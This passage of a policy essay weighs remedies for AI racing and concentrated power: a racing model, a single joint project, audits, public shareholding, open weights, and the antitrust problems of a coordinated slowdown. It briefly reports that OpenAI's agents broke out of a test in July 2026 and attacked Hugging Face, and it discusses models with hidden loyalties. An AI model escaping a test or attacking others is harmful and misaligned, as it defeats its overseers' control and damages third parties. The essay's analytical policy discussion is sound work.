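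The formula also assumes that developers' failures are independent, which is doubtful. Developers use similar methods and hire one another's staff, so a flaw that one company misses may be in everyone's models. If all twenty developers always failed together, the risk would be no higher than with one.

The assumption that all developers are equally careful is just as doubtful. If nineteen developers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a twentieth has a 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 7 per cent, and most of that risk comes from the twentieth. Finding and restraining that developer would reduce the risk far more than merging the other nineteen.

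### A model of the race to be first

The 1 per cent might itself rise as more developers compete. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple mathematical model of this.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

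A team gets 1 point if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If all are equally cautious, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

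$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, the chance is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. If enmity between the teams (*e*) falls to 0.5, the chance for five teams drops to 60 per cent, while two teams take full precautions, which removes the risk.

Transparency about capabilities can increase the danger. If every team can see how capable the others are, the chance of disaster at full enmity rises from 50 to 67 per cent for two teams, because a leader with a rival close behind takes more risks. Developers can see how close their rivals are from public rankings, but an audit could check a company's precautions without revealing this.

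Even in the model, adding teams doesn't always raise the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take most of the risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. The formulas give a 3 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five when *e* is 0.5 and *μ* is 5. Armstrong and his co-authors nevertheless thought encouraging groups to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

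Their model doesn't show whether merging would be wise overall, because it leaves out abuse of power. A success counts the same whether the winner shares the benefits or becomes a dictator, and people outside the teams aren't included. The model also assumes one race with one winner, whereas frontier developers have so far overtaken one another repeatedly. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, readers pointed out that some safety work makes a system more useful, and suggested adding a government regulator. Both could weaken the incentive to cut corners.

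### The case for and against one joint project

A government could end the race between AI developers in its own country by merging them into one project. In December 2024 Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought tentatively argued against having just one Western project to build AGI, mainly because it would concentrate so much power, though they found the question very uncertain.

A joint project could spend longer on safety without the risk of a domestic rival overtaking it. It could put the best safety researchers in one place, and officials would have only one organisation to inspect. But it might frighten China into moving faster, which could make the race between countries worse.

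The effect on theft is also unclear. A government could probably guard a project better than a company can, because its intelligence agencies could help. But a project that held the country's best AI would attract the most determined spies, and one successful theft could give them nearly everything.

The loss of outside checks is a more serious problem. If a company's models seem to have a hidden loyalty, a rival with equally good AI can test them, and an employee who objects can resign and work for that rival. Neither would be possible if there were only one project, and customers who disliked its terms would have no other supplier.

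Forethought's researchers have also studied Intelsat as a possible model for an international AI project. Intelsat was an organisation through which many countries jointly owned a satellite network from the 1960s. Shared ownership would make it harder for one president to take over. But the United States began with most of Intelsat's shares, and countries with no share in an AI project would depend on it as they now depend on American companies.

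A government can also merge AI companies later, in an emergency, but it might be unable to break up a project that controlled much better AI than anyone else. This is a good reason to delay a merger, though it would be weaker if AI began to improve so quickly that an emergency left no time for one.

### Which kind of power each remedy reaches

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith popularised the term "countervailing power" in 1952 for the way strong unions or large buyers could restrain strong companies. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity, listed eight sources of countervailing power for AI before a workshop in November 2024. Ibison's *AI and countervailing power in the UK* gives them as government, civil society, universities, workers, competitors, the media and whistleblowers, investors and other funders, and companies' own governance.

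Participants thought secrecy and lack of money held all of them back. Some questioned whether government belonged on the list. The British government had promised to publish records of the algorithms that public bodies use, but it had published only nine by the time of the workshop and 23 soon after. Participants also couldn't name one simple demand that everybody could support, such as the "duty of care" that had united campaigners for Britain's Online Safety Act.

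The lack of a single demand is less surprising if the remedies reach different kinds of power.

| Remedy | Market concentration | Political power | Control of AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust action | Reduces it directly | May reduce it indirectly | Hardly affects it |
| Public computing and models | Adds an alternative | Moves some to government | Covers public models only |
| Open weights | Reduces it for models, not chips | Has little direct effect | Gives it to every user |
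| Public shareholding | Leaves it alone | Depends on voting rights | Depends on voting rights |
| Citizens' assemblies | Affect it only through law | Share it, if decisions bind | Affect it only through law |
| Outside audits | Leave it alone | Give officials information | Expose misuse of it |
| Checks inside firms | Leave it alone | Have little effect | Limit executives |

#### Antitrust action

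Kevin Frazier and Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, want stronger scrutiny of AI acquisitions. They warn that regulators, who let a few social media giants buy young rivals, are repeating that mistake with AI. But partnerships can escape merger law altogether. The AI Now Institute's *Aggressively Weaponizing Scaled Assets to Lock In Absolute Advantage* criticizes the British competition authority for dropping its review of Microsoft's investment in the French developer Mistral in 2024 on the grounds that the two were still distinct companies.

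Antitrust action can intensify the race among AI developers by increasing their number, depending on where in the supply chain it happens. Splitting a frontier developer in two would create another competitor, while stopping Nvidia from buying Hugging Face would not. People who fear both monopoly and racing could therefore focus first on antitrust action in chips, cloud services and distribution.

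#### Public computing and public models

In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with open weights and published training data. A hospital can use Apertus without depending on an American developer, but the model was well behind the best commercial ones. The researchers also trained it on Nvidia chips, so public ownership of a model doesn't necessarily reduce dependence on the chip supplier.

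Public computers also give power to whoever allocates time on them. A minister could favour friendly researchers as easily as a cloud company could favour its best customers. An independent body that publishes its decisions would be safer than a ministry.

#### Open weights

Open-weight models give customers an alternative to accepting a company's terms. Panellists at a Department of Justice workshop in May 2024 discussed the benefits of open weights for competition between models and for new applications.

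But the developer can't recall an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous, and users can remove its safeguards. The illustration with twenty developers understates this problem, because anyone with enough computing power could run the model. Defenders get the same model as attackers, but a hospital may take months to fix software that a criminal can attack in an afternoon. The risk is small for a model that transcribes interviews and much larger for one as good at hacking as Claude Mythos, so it makes little sense to support or oppose all open-weight models.

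#### A public share in the companies

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports that 69 per cent of 1,690 American adults supported such a transfer in a July survey by the polling company Verasight. But Cawley (2026), in *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half*, describes growing support among employees. The difference matters because people who fear for their jobs may support the transfer more than pensioners do.

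It is also unclear who paid for the survey, so the result deserves the same caution as any poll that might have an interested sponsor. Stanciuc mentions that the wording of such questions affects the answers. Other objections are that the transfer would violate property rights and discourage investment, and that forecasts of mass job losses may be wrong. Someone who favours a share of AI profits in principle might reject the plan after hearing these objections.

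The payments would be modest at first. A half stake in each of two companies worth $1 trillion would be worth about $3,000 per American. A fund that paid out 3 per cent a year would give each person about $90, assuming it could sell shares in companies that don't yet make reliable profits. The payments could become much more important if AI replaced a large part of human work.

A public fund with non-voting shares in AI companies would share the money but leave executives in charge. If the fund held half the votes, it could help choose the companies' boards, and an administration that controlled it would then have power over both the companies and the army. The government would also have income that didn't depend on taxing workers, as oil states do. Independent trustees would reduce this danger if the president couldn't dismiss them.

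#### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen people to hear evidence and recommend a policy. The British group Pull the Plug wants such assemblies to make binding decisions about AI.

A citizens' assembly without legal authority mostly has the influence that politicians choose to give it. In Ireland, an assembly recommended liberalising the abortion law, and voters approved the change by about two to one in a 2018 referendum. But in France, President Macron promised in 2019 to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them.

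Companies can also invite the public to help write a model's rules. In 2023, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot in an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. This gave the participants some control over the model, but only because the company allowed it.

#### Outside audits

An audit can reveal that a company has cut corners or given an executive secret access, without adding another developer to the race. How reliable the audit is depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked for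 accuracy. These auditors reported pollution much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

Anthropic has accepted part of this argument. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's proposal that large developers hire evaluators with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator. But The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That contract gives Accenture a financial reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic.

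The magazine also objects that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and says it takes no money from AI companies, receives funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. This suggests that a public body should choose the evaluators, rather than a company or donors its critics distrust, though it doesn't show that METR's reports are biased.

#### Checks inside firms

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the formal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it in November 2023. He was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Employees can be a strong check on a company, but in this case their threat helped overturn the board's decision.

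Nvidia's board had a similar experience. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the board said on 17 November that it didn't intend to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive during a scandal. Within a week, President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors, and the board reinstated him. A board that gives way this quickly can hardly protect the public from an alliance between a president and a chief executive. The safeguards that Davidson and his co-authors propose against coups, such as security that binds the chief executive, would need support from outside the company too.

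### Do safety rules burden small firms most?

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues against Dario Amodei's call for compulsory audits on the grounds that their cost would burden small companies more than large ones. A $2 million audit would take 10 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 million, but only 0.01 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $20 billion. The article argues for making companies liable for harm instead. Liability grows with the harm a product does, but it works badly for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay for damage worth more than everything it owns.

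The usual reply is to exempt small companies, as California's SB 53 does for most of its duties. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Few start-ups could afford training on that scale. A post archived by The Code gives Anthropic's side of the argument, which is that its preferred form of pacing would slow only the best models and let smaller competitors catch up.

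That reply is fairly convincing about competition, but it creates a problem for safety. If the leaders slow down and everyone else catches up, more companies will have models near the dangerous level. The computing power needed to reach that level will probably also fall. Anthropic acknowledges this in proposing that thresholds eventually depend on what a model can do, which would require a small company with a dangerous model to follow the rules. Publicly funding its audit would reduce the burden without exempting the model.

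### Could an agreement to slow down be a cartel?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the aftermath as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer might prefer that everybody slow down but loses ground if it slows down alone.

Amodei proposed a way out on 12 September, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* summarises its three steps:

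1. Each company gives independent evaluators lasting access to its offices and systems, much as bank supervisors have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits. For instance, a model that can carry out certain cyber attacks would have to pass set safety tests before work on it continued. They might also limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI.
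3. Governments, including undemocratic ones, agree on limits and inspect one another.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The second step raises the legal problem, because competitors would be agreeing to restrict what they make.

American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition, but they treat a few kinds, including plain agreements to limit output, as illegal without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might treat a joint pause by AI labs this way. Even if it didn't, it might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competing on price would endanger the public.

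Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but so is the chance that anyone will pause. A contract that binds them all would work better but carry more legal risk. As an intermediate option, each company could sign separately with an auditor who triggers the pauses. Firm commitments, notification and penalties make a pause effective, but they also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement exists.

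The suspicion is also financial, because if all the developers trained new models less often, they would save billions while customers still paid for the existing ones. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) cites a European precedent. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. Those companies held back a technology that reduced harm, whereas AI developers say they would hold back one that could cause it. But the case shows that an agreement among engineers about technical standards can save their employers money while leaving the public worse off.

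Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a proposed class action filed that September. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* says the plaintiffs are four paying subscribers who claim a coordinated slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that AI should slow down for safety but object to private companies arranging it among themselves. The plaintiffs will have to prove an actual agreement, which is harder than showing that several chief executives said similar things in public.

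Senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill, according to a September report (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By early October, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging". He suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the leading companies from newcomers. Hanley and Rao (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) call the request "a ruse". Altman said that companies needn't wait for an exemption to start work.

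Ferguson's predecessor, Lina Khan, agrees with him on this, although they disagree on most other issues. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under President Biden, as saying that genuine safety work needs no exemption. Kanter's current successor, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any developer with a concern and pointed to a 2014 policy that assured companies they could share technical information about cyber attacks. That policy would be a good model for sharing warnings about dangerous flaws, but it doesn't cover agreements on when to release a product.

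Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reached a similar view in November. They opposed an exemption but wanted guidance, possibly through a procedure in which companies describe a plan and the Justice Department says whether it would challenge the plan. The department's answer would reassure companies only partly, because customers and state prosecutors could still sue.

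Felstead notes that a law requiring all developers to pause at the same point would largely remove the problem, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Sanders's S. 5493 would require such a pause. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, it would halt systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process was working, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations. The revised FRONTIER Act is a narrower option that, according to Lau and colleagues, would add audit and disclosure duties for AI that helps build its successors. Neither bill had become law by the start of December 2026. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for frontier safety rules but warns that divided government makes the result uncertain.

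A statutory pause would also give officials great power over who may build AI, the worry that began with Fable 5. Published tests, an automatic end date and a right of appeal would make it harder for a president to use the pause against a company he disliked.

### What both camps can support

Accountability groups and safety campaigners can most easily agree on compulsory audits by people the companies don't choose, public reports of serious incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers. These measures help a researcher looking for a hidden loyalty in an AI system. They also help a benefits claimant who wants to know why a system refused her, if the law covers such systems. In the 2025 ranking, civil society groups put binding red lines first and independent audits second. Both camps also have reason to oppose a private antitrust exemption and to doubt a voluntary promise such as the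 White House Accord.

They may still disagree about who should write the tests. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that government interest in extinction risk brought officials closer to the industry, because most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and companies led much of it. Safety campaigners could respond by supporting tests for discrimination and wrongful refusals alongside tests for dangerous capabilities, and by giving unions and patients' groups a say in the tests.

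Both camps could also support holding AI companies liable for harm and limiting political spending. The Pro-Human AI Declaration already calls for liability and for an end to companies' undue influence over the rules that govern them. Public shareholding is less likely to unite the camps, since it would give the public a financial interest in the growth of companies that PauseAI wants to slow down.

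Many critics of Big Tech see open-weight models as a way to avoid depending on a few suppliers, while safety campaigners worry that nobody can recall the copies after release. The two groups have a similar dispute over breaking up frontier developers. A single government project would concentrate control instead, which might please people who fear a race and alarm people who fear the government. A coalition could campaign for audits without settling these three questions, but it would have to settle them before drafting a law on who may build the most capable systems.
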